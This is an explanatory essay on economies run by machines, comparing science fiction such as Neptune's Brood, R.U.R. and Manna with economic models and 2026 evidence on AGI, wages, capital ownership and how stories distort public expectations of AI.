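*Neptune's Brood* (2013) takes place around the year 7000, when the robots' descendants call themselves humanity and have settled many other stars. They have brought back *Homo sapiens* three times, without much success, and call it the Fragile. The heroine, Krina Alizond-114, is a historian of bank fraud. People in her society are born owing their parent the cost of making them, and are not free until they have worked off the debt, according to the blog review *Neptune's Brood* (2023).

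In Charles Stross's novel *Neptune's Brood*, colonies start out in debt. Stross recalls in *Charles Stross on Slow, Fast, and Very Long-Term Cryptocurrencies* that he used to ask space settlement enthusiasts who would pay for it, and that the novel became his answer. Its characters use three kinds of money. Fast money is ordinary cash. Medium money measures lasting things such as buildings and space elevators, and stays within one star system. Slow money is for debts between stars.

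Stross's starships travel at about 1 per cent of the speed of light, so even the nearest star is nearly 500 years away. A starship costs at least a year's output of an entire solar system and can carry only a small crew, whose first job is to build a laser receiver. The crew then hires the specialists it lacks from other stars. They send their minds as data, and the colony makes bodies for them. A new colony has nothing to sell yet, so it pays for all this with promises, which back slow money.

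A payment in slow money becomes valid only when a bank in a third star system has signed it. Suppose three stars are four light years from each other. A buyer at the first star sends money to a seller at the second, and it arrives four years later. The seller sends it to the bank at the third star for a signature and gets the signed copy back after eight more years. The money has taken twelve years to travel four light years, so it has moved at a third of the speed of light, which is the limit Stross gives.

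The delay makes slow money useless for everyday purchases, but it has advantages over such distances. Nobody can quickly spend the same dollar twice. Strange Horizons adds that the owner of a slow dollar can trust that its value won't collapse before the news arrives. Interest is also tiny. The novel gives a rate of 0.001 per cent and describes it as mounting up over a few centuries. If that is a yearly rate, though, a debt grows by only half a per cent in 500 years and takes about 69,000 years to double, so a colony's burden is the original debt rather than the interest.

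The easiest way for a colony to pay off its founding debt is to found more colonies. Suppose a colony owes its founders 100 slow dollars. It launches two ships, and each new colony starts out owing it 100. It settles its own debt by giving its founders one of these debts, and keeps the other as savings. Everyone's books balance, but the total owed has gone from 100 to 200. If every new colony does the same, the total reaches about 105 million after twenty rounds, when a million young colonies are each looking for two empty star systems. Slow ships would run out of reachable stars long before the galaxy was full.

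The economist Robin Hanson (2013), in *Financing Starships*, calls this a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money, and doesn't think investors would accept it. He thinks a starship would have to earn its money by selling passage. In the novel the colony pays migrants, but Hanson thinks migrants would pay the colony, because people in crowded systems would pay a lot to reach a place with plenty of room. He also asks why anybody would launch a ship while there is still room to grow at home, or why investors would lend money when they could buy shares.

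His point about passengers is strong. But "Ponzi" is a little unfair, as one of his readers replied, because the colonies do get built. A housing bubble is a closer comparison, because if slow money collapsed, many creditors would lose their savings but the mines and cities would still be there.

Enforcement is a harder problem. In the novel, a creditor can't profitably seize a colony that refuses to pay, because a warship costs more than it could bring home. Other systems could presumably refuse to sign the colony's payments or send it more specialists. That would deter a young colony much more than an old one that can make everything it needs, so high closure would make default easier. Distance also helps the swindlers Krina's profession studies, since a creditor ten light years away can't learn of a fraud until ten years after it happens.

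### Is it an economy if it serves nobody?

Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that "consumption is the sole end and purpose of all production". On this view, a network of factories that supplied nobody would have no purpose, and it would make no sense to call it rich. Similarly, the 2008 *System of National Accounts*, the official rules statisticians use to measure output, does not count a purely natural process as production. It counts farmed fish as output because someone is in charge of them, but not fish that breed in the open ocean. By this rule, the activity of Lem's flies after human extinction would clearly not be production, and that of Dick's factories probably would not be either.

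A network of machines that kept producing and trading after human extinction could still be called an economy because it would face economic problems. A factory's one ton of tungsten could be used for drills or for magnets, and some uses would leave the factory with more machines the next year than others. John von Neumann's growth model has prices even though it has no consumers. An outside observer could measure the network's output and find waste in it, and economists could apply most of their methods to it unchanged.

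Both answers are consistent, but the first is more useful here because it separates cases that the second treats alike. Stross's robots want things, pay for them and can be disappointed by what they get, so they have an economy in the full sense, and human extinction has only changed who takes part. If the settlements in Dick's story were empty, the network's deliveries could not disappoint anybody. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014) as "a Disneyland without children", a future of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them.

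The Robots who fill their warehouses at the end of *R.U.R.* are a borderline case. By then they fear death and are desperate for the secret of life, so their economy has somebody to serve, but nothing in the warehouses is any use to them.

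## Would competition from machines push wages below the cost of living?

A weaver in *R.U.R.* can keep his job only if he accepts 0.3 cents an hour. In *Accelerando*, the price of uploaded people's labour keeps falling. The residents of Terrafoam in *Manna* can't sell their labour at all, because robots do everything. All three stories assume that people can't earn a living once machines can do their work more cheaply. Many economists would object that this doesn't follow, because of comparative advantage.

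### Trading with a better machine

The machine in the first example of comparative advantage can bake 100 loaves or mend 10 coats in an hour, while a person can bake 2 loaves or mend 1 coat. A town has one such machine, ten people and ten torn coats. If the machine mends the coats and the people bake, the town has 20 loaves after an hour, but if they swap jobs, it has 100. The machine's owner therefore has a reason to hire people even though they are worse than his machine at both jobs. If he pays 5 loaves a coat, he keeps 50 loaves and each mender earns 5, instead of the 2 she could have baked.

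Trade would still work if the machine could bake a million loaves or mend 100,000 coats an hour, because it would give up ten loaves for each coat it mended. So people would have something to sell, however good the machines became.

If anyone can rent a machine for $1 an hour, and it mends a coat in six minutes, the job costs 10 cents. A person who takes an hour to mend the same coat can therefore earn no more than 10 cents an hour. A minimum wage of $7.25 wouldn't help her, because employers would rent the machine instead. But if a loaf of bread costs 1 cent, her hourly wage buys ten loaves. If machines get cheaper, her wage and the price of bread fall together, so she can still buy ten loaves.

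She gets fewer loaves if machines improve at mending but not at baking. Once a machine can mend 50 coats an hour, her hourly wage buys two loaves. It can't fall further in this example, because she could stop mending and bake two loaves an hour herself.

Competition for land removes this protection. Wheat for bread grows in fields that the machines' owners may want for solar panels and computers. In the table, a machine still costs $1 an hour and mends 10 coats in that time, but the rent on the land needed for each loaf rises.

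| | Machine time per loaf | Land per loaf | Price of a loaf | Loaves for an hour's mending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap land | 1 cent | 1 cent | 2 cents | 5 |
| Rent rises tenfold | 1 cent | 10 cents | 11 cents | 0.9 |
| Rent rises a hundredfold | 1 cent | 100 cents | 101 cents | 0.1 |

In the last row, she works ten hours for a loaf. Growing her own wheat won't help unless she owns a field, because she would pay the same rent for land. She still gains from trade, since a tenth of a loaf an hour is better than nothing, but she starves because it isn't enough to live on.

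Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that wages could fall below the cost of living because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning technology that can replace human workers at every task. When only people work, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and the survivors become scarce enough to earn more. If AGI can do the same work, wages can fall to the cost of the energy that runs it, which may be much less than the cost of feeding a person.

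Barnett uses a standard equation for output,

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c,

where L is labour (including AGI), K is capital such as factories and railways, W is land, A is the level of technology, and the exponents add up to 1. The wage is what one more worker adds, which is a × Y ÷ L. Let a, b and c be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If AGI multiplies labour by a thousand and nothing else changes, the wage falls to about 6 per cent of its old level. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage only halves, and technology that doubled everyone's output would restore it.

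In the near future, the danger is mostly that software multiplies faster than anyone can build factories and railways. Land matters more in the very long run, because technology can't improve forever. Barnett calculates that even 1 per cent annual growth for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100, but these are guesses and don't come from the equation.

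### What happened to the horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to farm horses, which tractors had first made less important and then replaced. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960.

The horses always kept a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as work on steep or narrow ground, where their disadvantage against machines was smallest. But a horse's wage is its feed, and at the peak roughly a quarter of the country's harvested cropland grew feed for horses and mules. Once ploughing with a tractor cost less than feeding a horse, farmers stopped breeding horses and used the land for something else. Some horses still work, mainly in recreation. *On comparative advantage and AGI* concludes that people may keep some jobs too, as entertainers or companions, but that no economic law ensures enough jobs for everyone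 who wants one.

The comparison with horses also fails in other ways. Horses couldn't own property or vote, and their owners decided whether they bred. People whose work has lost its value can still live on rent, dividends or a pension, and they can elect a government that pays them. These protections only help people who own something or whose votes still count.

People can also learn new trades. Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, notes that nobody in 1950 worked in digital media marketing or as a dance therapist, and that new human tasks seem to have appeared faster than machines have taken over old ones. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reply that a new job usually combines old abilities. Writing instructions for an AI system, for example, means deciding what you want, typing, reading the answer and judging it. A machine with all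 these abilities can do the new job as soon as the job appears, so Smith's history is reassuring only as long as machines lack some of the abilities that new jobs need.

In a toy model described in *Learning more from horse employment history*, people can stay employed at wages above subsistence if the technology that makes them more productive keeps up with the technology that replaces them. If the first improves by 1 or 2 per cent a year and the second by more than 10 per cent, human labour eventually becomes obsolete.

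### When would wages start to fall?

Machines have raised most people's wages over the last two centuries, so anyone who expects them to lower wages has to explain what will change. Robin Hanson offered an explanation in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). He pictures tasks as a landscape, with the most human ones, such as gourmet cooking, on high ground, and machines as a rising sea. When machines take over one task, the tasks left to people often become more valuable. Mass-produced cars lowered the pay of saddle makers but raised that of machinists and car designers. However, if the landscape has a wide plateau, where machines are almost as good as people at a great many tasks, a small further improvement would let machines take over all of those tasks.

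Hanson expected this to happen through software copies of human brains, which would be about as good as people at most things. If machines took over every task, most people could not live on their wages, even though the economy would grow enormously. Farming and then industry had each sped up growth by a factor of 60 to 250, and another such jump would shorten the economy's doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. (Hanson says a week to a month, which is faster than his own factors imply.) Two past jumps are weak evidence for a third, but the argument about wages doesn't need one, because it depends only on how many tasks machines take over and how suddenly.

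Korinek and Suh turn a similar idea into equations. They assume that machines master tasks in order of difficulty, and that tasks are complements, so that doing more of one is of little use without the others. A country has, say, ten units of machinery for each unit of labour, and a unit of either does the same amount of work. When machines can do half the tasks, each of those tasks has ten times as much machinery as each of the others has labour. Labour is scarce and well paid. When machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks, or about 91 per cent, the workers have crowded into so few tasks that labour is no longer scarcer than machinery. From then on, a unit of labour earns only what a unit of machinery earns. In general, with k units of machinery per unit of labour, this happens when the automated share of tasks reaches

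k ÷ (1 + k).

Wages can fall suddenly. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, they rise steeply until machines do about 80 per cent of the tasks, and soon afterwards drop by about 85 per cent. Building more machinery postpones the drop. With 99 units of machinery per unit of labour, the threshold is 99 per cent of tasks. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment, and simulate four versions of it. In the table, the start date of the collapse in the fastest version comes from the summary in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024).

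| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A steady fraction of the remaining tasks each year, never all | They rise forever |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | They rise, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | They begin to collapse in year 3 |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks very soon, but a long tail remains | They collapse, then recover as investment catches up |

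The dates are assumptions, taken from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's guess that AGI was 5 to 20 years away. The last scenario is the most interesting for judging the stories, because its collapse looks permanent to the people living through it but turns out to be temporary.

### Can wages collapse and still be higher than before?

The outlook for wages is better in Restrepo's model, in which computers can do all valuable work. He proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI, even if computing power grows without limit. They could move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce, so they must earn at least that much where they are.

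This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's result, because the two models measure wages against different starting points. Restrepo's economy before AGI has no computing power or other machinery, so people who move to the zone leave nothing useful behind. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse to the level they would have had if nobody had ever automated anything. In both models, the floor is roughly what people can produce unaided. Today's workers earn far more than that because they have lorries, looms and power stations to work with, so a fall to that floor would feel like a collapse to them.

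Restrepo adds that the proof fails if the zone competes with the AGI economy for land or energy, as the coat mender does. He thinks the problem would be limited because AGI would help expand the supply of both.

His model also caps a worker's wage at the value of the computing power that would do the same work. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. If a chip performs 10^15 and rents for $2 an hour, matching a brain costs between $20 and $2,000 an hour, which would allow very good wages. But software doesn't have to imitate a whole brain to do a clerk's job. If one chip can do an hour of the clerk's work in ten minutes, the ceiling is 33 cents an hour.

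He divides work into bottlenecks, such as producing food and energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. Computers eventually take over all the bottlenecks. Some supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality, design and customer support, may stay with people because using computers for it would waste computing power. But work that isn't needed for growth can still be cheap to automate, and the last two examples already look doubtful. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Goldman Sachs analysis in which graphic design and customer service are among the fields where the job market has weakened.

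### Wages, shares and living standards

Labour's share of income can fall without wages falling, and neither fall has to make people poorer. The table compares a simple economy today with two futures in which output is ten times as high. The last column assumes that the government taxes income from capital at 10 per cent and divides the revenue equally among everyone, and that the tax doesn't reduce output.

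| | Output per person | Wage | Labour's share | Income with an average share of capital | Income with no capital | No capital, with the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $100 | $60 | 60% | $100 | $60 | $64 |
| Higher wages | $1,000 | $90 | 9% | $1,000 | $90 | $181 |
| Lower wages | $1,000 | $30 | 3% | $1,000 | $30 | $127 |

Restrepo's model resembles the second row. Wages are higher than before, yet labour's share of income falls toward zero because computing power grows while the number of people stays the same. The stories resemble the third row, in which a person who owns nothing loses half her income. A fairly small tax would still leave her twice as well off as today, so poverty in a country as rich as Brain's America is a political choice.

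In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel worry about who owns the capital. They argue that investment by the rich eventually helped workers in the past, because new tools needed people to use them and so made labour more valuable. Robots can work without people, so after full automation nearly all income would go to owners, and the families who were richest at the transition and saved the most would own nearly everything. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, and 42 per cent owned no shares in 2022. Many others own mainly a house, which would be of little use to an automated economy. Trammell and Patel recommend a steep, worldwide tax on capital.

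In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) objects that capital's share could easily rise to 60 or 80 per cent and stop there. It reaches 100 per cent only if investment stays worthwhile however much capital already exists. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year because better models replace it, and savers want a 3 per cent return for waiting, a machine has to earn 33 per cent a year forever. He also warns that a tax on capital would discourage investment and so lower wages as long as workers still need machines.

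The warning about taxes is convincing for the transition. Trammell and Patel accept that a flat tax on consumption would discourage saving less, though they doubt that it would keep ownership from concentrating. The objection about obsolescence is weaker, because chips go out of date only as the same money buys more computing each year. Albrecht also relies on estimates showing that firms don't easily swap workers for machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse at the same threshold no matter how poorly one task substitutes for another, so estimates from before the threshold are of little use in predicting it.

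In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz complains that people in these debates often leave their key assumptions unstated. One is that courts will keep protecting people's property. Every figure in the table depends on this assumption, which fails in *Accelerando*, where nobody protects the people who own the Earth.

### Jobs and pay by late 2026

In late 2026, the clearest signs of change in American employment are among young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 16 per cent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers was stable. The number of jobs changed more than pay did.

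The researchers updated their work in August 2026. According to 冷眸 (2026), in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, a Chinese-language article about the update, a similar measure of the gap grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. The gap grew mostly because firms hired fewer young people. It shrinks when the researchers allow for education, and some of it opened before generative AI was widespread. The 19 per cent is therefore not the share of young people who lost their jobs to AI.

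*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment as a whole has also fallen, by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. White-collar employment is now 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic trend. AI may be part of the reason, but so may higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Two 2026 studies discussed in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* support the explanations other than AI, because they find that job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI began to fall in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

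Other researchers find no effect on employment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment among new American graduates in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, reported in EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), also found no clear link between AI use and employment. These results are compatible with the payroll study, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer may take a job in a shop and not count as unemployed.

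Evidence on pay is scarcer and points in a different direction. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations by how much their workers actually use AI. After 2023, real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent in the occupations that used it most, with no detectable loss of jobs. The lowest-paid quarter of workers did worse, while there was no significant effect on top earners. If this is right, employers are keeping the gains from AI instead of dismissing people. But the study uses data for whole occupations, so it could easily miss a fall in hiring among the young.

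Companies still blame few layoffs on AI. Wilkins puts the total at 208,000 since May 2023, or about 5,000 a month, while employers nationwide lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

Wages have not collapsed, but this is weak evidence that they won't. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages are still rising when machines can do four fifths of all tasks. A worker there who looked only at past pay would see no reason to worry until shortly before wages fell. A bad year for graduates is not evidence that the fall has begun, either.

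### What would decide it

Some jobs may stay human because customers or voters want them to. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. In their model, enough of them can keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Restrepo doubts that people would be so loyal. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist, or on a human doctor for a sick child when a machine doctor was far better. Bartenders may be safer than doctors, as in *Player Piano*, because a customer loses little by choosing a human. In a rich economy, even a modest preference for human services could support wages. If people spent 6 per cent of the $1,000 in the table on those services, the average wage would be $60, the same as today.

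That wage supports a person only if food and housing stay cheap, which depends on how much land and energy the machines need. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5 per cent of world income. They expect this share to stay low for a long time, then rise towards 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Rising rents would be an early sign of the coat mender's problem. Governments can tax land, which can't be moved abroad, and the revenue would grow as the problem got worse.

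Capital is harder to tax because it can move, and rapid growth makes moving easier. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, Trammell and Patel estimate that the second country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade. At 100 per cent a year, it takes one year. Giving people shares early would avoid part of this problem, because the owners would then include those who need the income.

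Governments could also support work itself. Korinek and Suh find that slower automation could raise wages considerably, but the economy would lose a growing share of its possible output. Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents and whose essay Irwin and Brown quote, would spend the gains from AI on jobs in care, education and public services instead of relying on cash payments. He argues that workers can demand better conditions when employers compete for them. Machines that could do the same care work for less would weaken that bargaining power, unless the government kept hiring people.

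## What do the habits of storytelling distort?

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse without a villain, a rebel or a hero. Few readers would finish a novel without such characters, so writers add them. The distortions that result are fairly regular, and a reader who knows the direction of each can partly correct for them.

### Someone has to matter

A plot needs a person whose choices change what happens. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), written with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, observes that storytelling tends to favour human actors in human dramas. This makes it hard to tell a story whose premise is that people no longer matter.

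Stories tend to keep their main characters at the center of events. In fiction about an economy that has outgrown people, this makes people look more important than the premise allows, and so makes a machine economy look easier to influence. In *Accelerando*, posthuman minds are taking planets apart, yet they keep running into one family, the Macxes, and corporate bailiffs cross the solar system for the family's cat. If the economy had outgrown people, the Macxes would more likely learn about it when their savings stopped buying food.

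Bradbury's story about an automated house has no living people in it, but it is only a few pages long. Čapek still had an epilogue to write after the massacre in *R.U.R.*, and the Robots spare Alquist, which gives them a human to talk to.

The hero's lifespan also limits how long the change can take. In *Manna*, Jacob is fifteen when the first headset arrives, and he moves into Terrafoam later in his own lifetime. That pace is possible, since American farms lost most of their horses in about forty years, and readers in 2026 have less reason to object to it than readers in 2003 had. But Brain jumps from one turning point in Jacob's life to the next and leaves out most of the politics in between. In the story, America passes no law that slows the software down, whereas New York City was already regulating fast-food schedules in 2017. Change therefore looks smoother and harder to resist than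 it probably would be.

### One machine and one culprit

EPICAC XIV sets every price in *Player Piano*, and a single product directs half of American workers in *Manna*. One named system is easier for readers to remember than a market. In reality, a pizza driver may get her shifts from one company's software and her safety score from another's. Rival suppliers would have to agree to share records before they could run a blacklist like Manna's, and some would rather keep their data to themselves. A single system therefore makes exclusion look more complete than it would be under competing firms. It also makes exclusion look easier to stop, because a crowd can smash the Ilium Works but couldn't end two hundred small software contracts that way.

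Films also distort the picture because they need physical characters, so they often show machines as humanoid robots. The Royal Society warns that discussion of work goes wrong if it covers only robots that replace humans directly. Many travel agents, for example, lost their customers to booking websites rather than to robots.

A revolt or a conspiracy gives a slow process a date and someone to blame. Sobol plans everything in *Daemon*, and the Robots of *R.U.R.* issue a manifesto. The American job figures for late 2026 show no revolt or conspiracy. The clearest warning sign in them is that firms are hiring fewer young people, and a reader waiting for an uprising would miss it, much as the early reviewers of *R.U.R.* overlooked the unemployment in the play. Higbie finds that more recent robot stories focus on shootouts between people and machines, with work now a background detail if it appears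 at all.

### Refuges and happy endings

Earlier drafts of *R.U.R.* ended with the Robots' triumph, according to Higbie. Čapek wrote to Olga Scheinpflugová, whom he later married, that this logical ending had thrown him into despair. It seemed to mirror their thwarted relationship, and he feared that his warning would save nothing. So he let two Robots fall in love and, apparently, become able to have children. Higbie thinks he did this partly to imagine a future with her. The ending is good evidence of Čapek's state of mind in 1920, but not of whether Robots could survive without the recipe for making them.

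Jacob's rescue in *Manna* is just as convenient, since it depends on shares his father happened to buy. Endings like these make readers too hopeful that there will be somewhere else to go.

Storytelling has a stronger bias toward futures that go wrong. The Royal Society points out that engaging utopias are notoriously hard to write, because a perfect world is dull. Most of the plot of *Manna* takes place in a dystopian America, while the utopian Australia is presented through a guided tour. Even stories that end happily are usually mostly about things going wrong.

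### Missing bills and deliberate exaggeration

Writers often leave out whatever slows the plot, as Suarez did with his program's failures. Without breakdowns, lawsuits and repair bills, machines look more capable than they would be. A thriller writer would cut the kind of mistake that Luna, the AI shopkeeper, made when it lost track of its own attendance policy. Leaving out taxes and property law makes people's losses look like the result of technology alone, although a government could change both.

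Satire exaggerates on purpose. Pohl gave a poor man twenty-six rooms to make fun of consumption, so the number isn't an estimate. Higbie calls *R.U.R.* deliberately melodramatic and satirical, and says it mocks industrialists, reformers and radicals. The prices Busman quotes in the play are lines written for a businessman in a comedy, so they don't show how cheap labour will become. Satire usually misleads readers more about the size of a change than about its direction, and the risk grows when later readers no longer know what the author was mocking.

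### A mind the writer cannot imagine

A more patient writer could avoid most of these distortions, but patience doesn't help much in portraying a mind cleverer than the writer's own. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge met this problem as a teenager. In 1962 he planned a story about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer, in which scientists would first try the device on chimpanzees. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls that his younger sister found the idea pretty dull except for the chimpanzee. He wrote the chimpanzee's story, and John W. Campbell bought it for the magazine *Analog*. Vinge meant to follow it with the "important story", which would have a human hero. When he later tried something similar, Campbell told him that he couldn't write this story and neither could anyone else.

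Vinge's *Technological Singularity*, a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, describes the same difficulty for science fiction writers as a group. He used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which technology creates minds greater than human ones. Writers who tried to work out in detail what technology might do were running into "an opaque wall across the future". They could once put the unknowable millions of years away, but now they reasoned that it was only decades away. Vinge added in a later version that these writers have a "bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines are possible or keeping them away from the plot.

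He used such tricks himself in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), whose main characters skip over the event in a kind of suspended time and come out to find nearly everyone else gone. In *Superhuman Imagination*, an interview with Reason, he says that what follows the Singularity is as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm.

Vinge distinguishes minds that are faster than ours from minds that are better. A writer can portray a faster mind by spending a month on a reply that the character gives in a second. But Vinge argues that a dog's mind would probably not arrive at any human insight, even if it ran fast enough to live a thousand years of dog life. Likewise, extra time probably won't let a writer portray a mind better than their own.

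The Vile Offspring in *Accelerando* are supposed to be better minds than ours, so Stross shows them mostly from outside, through refugees, a guidebook and a cat. When their companies do appear, they seem no smarter than people and fall for a disguised pyramid scheme. When they are out of sight, they seem nearly perfect, because no human witness could tell whether they had made a mistake. The market therefore looks too stupid in some scenes and too efficient in others, and the reader can't judge where between the two a realistic version would fall.

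A view from outside is still useful. Few people know how a bank prices its loans, but they notice when their mortgage payments go up. Stross's refugees know that Earth is in danger, which is reason enough to leave. Vinge also thought that some of what came before the wall could be foreseen. He expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs until the old predictions of technological unemployment came true.

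### Fictional evidence

A reader who allows for all these habits could still misjudge how likely the story is. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of AI, warns against treating a story's events as observations of what would happen. Nobody who had seen *The Terminator* hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of its nuclear war. But when someone proposes building a very smart AI, he says, people ask whether that led to nuclear war in the film, as though the film had recorded events on another planet.

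Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Someone had cited a character in *Marooned in Realtime* as a sign that Vinge didn't expect much from linking brains to computers. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the man had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the man was fictional.

He argues that even a careful novelist cannot say "I don't know". A forecaster can give a 30 per cent chance to one weapon and 20 per cent to another, but a novelist has to give the hero a particular weapon. Each such choice makes the story more vivid but also makes the story as a whole less probable.

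*Burdensome Details*, which Yudkowsky published a month earlier, describes a 1982 experiment in which professional forecasters made this mistake. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the suspension would follow. The second group gave higher figures, even though the first group's question covered a suspension for any reason, including an invasion of Poland. Some people make the mistake because they misread the question and take "a suspension" to mean "a suspension without an invasion". When experimenters rule out such misreadings, fewer people make it, but it remains common.

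*Manna* can serve as an example, with invented probabilities:

| What happens | Chance, if everything above it happens | Chance of the whole story so far |
|---|---|---|
| Software manages most fast-food restaurants | 60% | 60% |
| Robots replace the crews | 50% | 30% |
| Most other workers lose their jobs too | 30% | 9% |
| The government houses them instead of paying them | 10% | 0.9% |
| The housing consists of windowless cubes | 10% | 0.09% |

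The complete story has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, but a reader who has just followed Jacob into his five-by-ten-foot room may find the last row of the table the easiest to believe.

Even if the Terrafoam cubes are ridiculous, there is still reason to worry, because workers could end up poor in other ways. Suppose that, if most workers lose their jobs, there is a 40 per cent chance that they end up poor in one way or another. The chance of reaching that outcome by this route is then 9 per cent × 40 per cent, or 3.6 per cent, which is forty times the chance of the cubes. Other routes, including ones that don't involve restaurants, would add to it.

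Yudkowsky also worries that stories narrow the questions people ask. He thinks most of the work in answering an open question is finding the possibilities that deserve attention, and that anyone who starts with "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped that work. Similarly, people who choose between Brain's America and Brain's Australia overlook pensions and taxes. Yudkowsky's claim that glimpsing a single word can strongly influence our estimates is less convincing, because several well-known experiments of this kind failed to replicate.

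### What stories are good for

In her 1976 introduction to *The Left Hand of Darkness*, Ursula K. Le Guin wrote that science fiction "is not predictive; it is descriptive." She compared extrapolation to feeding mice huge doses of a food additive, which almost always ends in cancer. A writer who intensifies one trend, she argued, will nearly always arrive at the loss of liberty or the end of life on Earth. She offered her own novel as a thought experiment meant to describe the present, in which the writer supposes that something is so and sees what happens.

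This defence suits Vonnegut, who was writing about General Electric, and largely suits Stross, who was writing during the internet boom and the crash that followed. It suits Brain less well, because he supplies version numbers and prices, and the Australia Project reads like a proposal. Le Guin's defence of authors doesn't conflict with Yudkowsky's criticism of readers. She agrees with him that society sometimes puts "an entirely mistaken trust" in its artists by using them as futurologists.

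Fiction can also reveal a mechanism, in which case it hardly matters that the events never happened. One test is whether the argument still works without the invented parts. The competition that forces every manufacturer to buy Robots in *R.U.R.* passes, as does the blacklist in *Manna*. The worldwide end of births in *R.U.R.* and the budget for the Australia Project in *Manna* do not.

Le Guin's phrase "see what happens" is a little generous, because a novelist decides the result of a thought experiment as well as its set-up. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose instead simulating a future technology, assigning participants to different versions of it and measuring what they think and do. For example, two groups could work a shift under Manna's headset, with only one group having a right of appeal to a human manager. Rahwan and his colleagues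 concede that such experiments face serious threats to their validity, and an afternoon in a simulated restaurant is very different from years in a real one.

### Do the stories change what people believe?

In a 2018 report, the Royal Society argued that storytelling distorts how people see AI, and warned that false fears could lead governments to regulate the wrong things. It noted that many British news outlets illustrated AI safety with the Terminator, while the usual image of an intelligent machine in Japan was Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat. The report grew out of four workshops with more than 150 experts, so it offers informed opinion rather than measurement.

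Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots* (2019), surveyed 1,078 people in Britain. They used a scheme by Cave and Dihal that pairs four hopes about AI with four fears. The hope of ease, for example, goes with the fear of obsolescence. Three of the eight bear most closely on a machine economy:

| | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease: AI does more tasks for us | 53% | 13% | 48% |
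| Obsolescence: AI replaces the need for humans | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Uprising: computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |

More people were concerned about obsolescence than about an uprising, which would be surprising if the *Terminator* films had formed their views. However, the question on obsolescence mentioned relationships and socialising as well as jobs, so some of the concern was not about work. When people described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. Every title they gave was a film or a television series, so novels like *Player Piano* probably had little direct influence on these answers.

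Stories may affect what people can imagine more than what they expect. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before the rise of generative AI and half after. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future and a very good one, and separately to say what they thought would happen. The students imagined bad futures easily. About a third used a story's title as shorthand, and one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Another feared that machines would leave people with nothing useful to do, as in the film *WALL-E*. The good futures were brief and vague, such as better healthcare and safer countries.

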